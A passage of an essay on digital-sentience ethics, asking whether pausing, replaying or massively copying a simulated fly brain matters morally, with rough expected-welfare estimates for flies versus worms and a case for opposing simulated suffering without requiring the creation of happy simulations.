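While a model is paused, its numbers are stored but not updated, so on a functionalist view it feels nothing until it resumes. The pause wouldn't change what it feels afterwards, because the next step starts from the same numbers. Ordinary simulations already stop constantly while the computer does other work, and if such gaps destroyed experience, few programs could have any. Pausing a model in pain therefore stops the pain until the model resumes, and deleting the file would end it permanently.

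Replaying a simulation can mean showing a video of the network's activity or computing that activity again. A video computes nothing, so functionalists have no reason to think that it feels. But *A real fly brain*, a fly model that runs in a web browser, recalculates the same neurons whenever someone opens a shared run. If 10,000 people open the link, their computers simulate the same short stretch of fly activity 10,000 times. Functionalists who agree with Bostrom should count all 10,000 runs, while someone who accepts replication futility should count one.

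### A million contented flies

After Eon's announcement in March 2026, someone asked online whether running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions could increase total welfare. The person leaned towards yes, but became much less confident after reading Eon's account of what the model leaves out.

By the same formula, and on the middle estimate, keeping a million flies at the top of their range instead of the bottom would do roughly as much good as moving one person from the worst possible state to the best. If renting a GPU cost $2 an hour, the 100,000-GPU cluster would cost $4.8 million a day. On the high estimate, that money would do as much good as helping 1,000 people in this way, at $4,800 per person per day, but doctors can relieve severe pain for much less.

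Flies might not provide the most expected welfare for a given amount of computing power, either. The computing power for one fly could run about 550 simple worms. With square-root weights and the illustrative 1 in 8,000 chance that a worm model is sentient, those worms would provide about three times as much expected welfare as the fly. With weights proportional to neuron count, the fly would provide about eight times as much as the worms. Kent similarly worries that an artificial intelligence with the goal of creating as many emulated human lives as possible might find the easiest life to emulate and run it everywhere.

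Nobody knows what would make a fly model content, assuming that it can feel at all. The models have no hunger to satisfy, and Minnick's and Asis's versions differ even in how they represent a fly's processing of smells. A programmer who misjudged which activity was pleasant would repeat the mistake a million times. If there were a 60% chance that the chosen state was good and a 40% chance that it was equally bad, the expected benefit would be only a fifth of what it would be if the state were certainly good.

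Anyone who accepts the proposal must accept that the models have some chance of feeling, that near-identical copies add up, and that creating happy beings is good in itself. They should then worry just as much about large numbers of badly treated models. They are also close to accepting the rebugnant conclusion, since they have no obvious reason to stop at using spare computers.

Some reasons for rejecting the proposal also rule out concern about large numbers of suffering simulations. If the model can't feel anything, it can't suffer either. If copies add nothing, a million punished flies are no worse than one. The remaining option is to hold that suffering makes the world worse but that there is no need to create happy beings. Many people already think this way about children. They see no duty to have a child who would be happy, but think it would be wrong to have one whose life would be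 nothing but agony. Someone with this view can decline to build the fly heaven and still object to running a million copies of a model that might be in pain.
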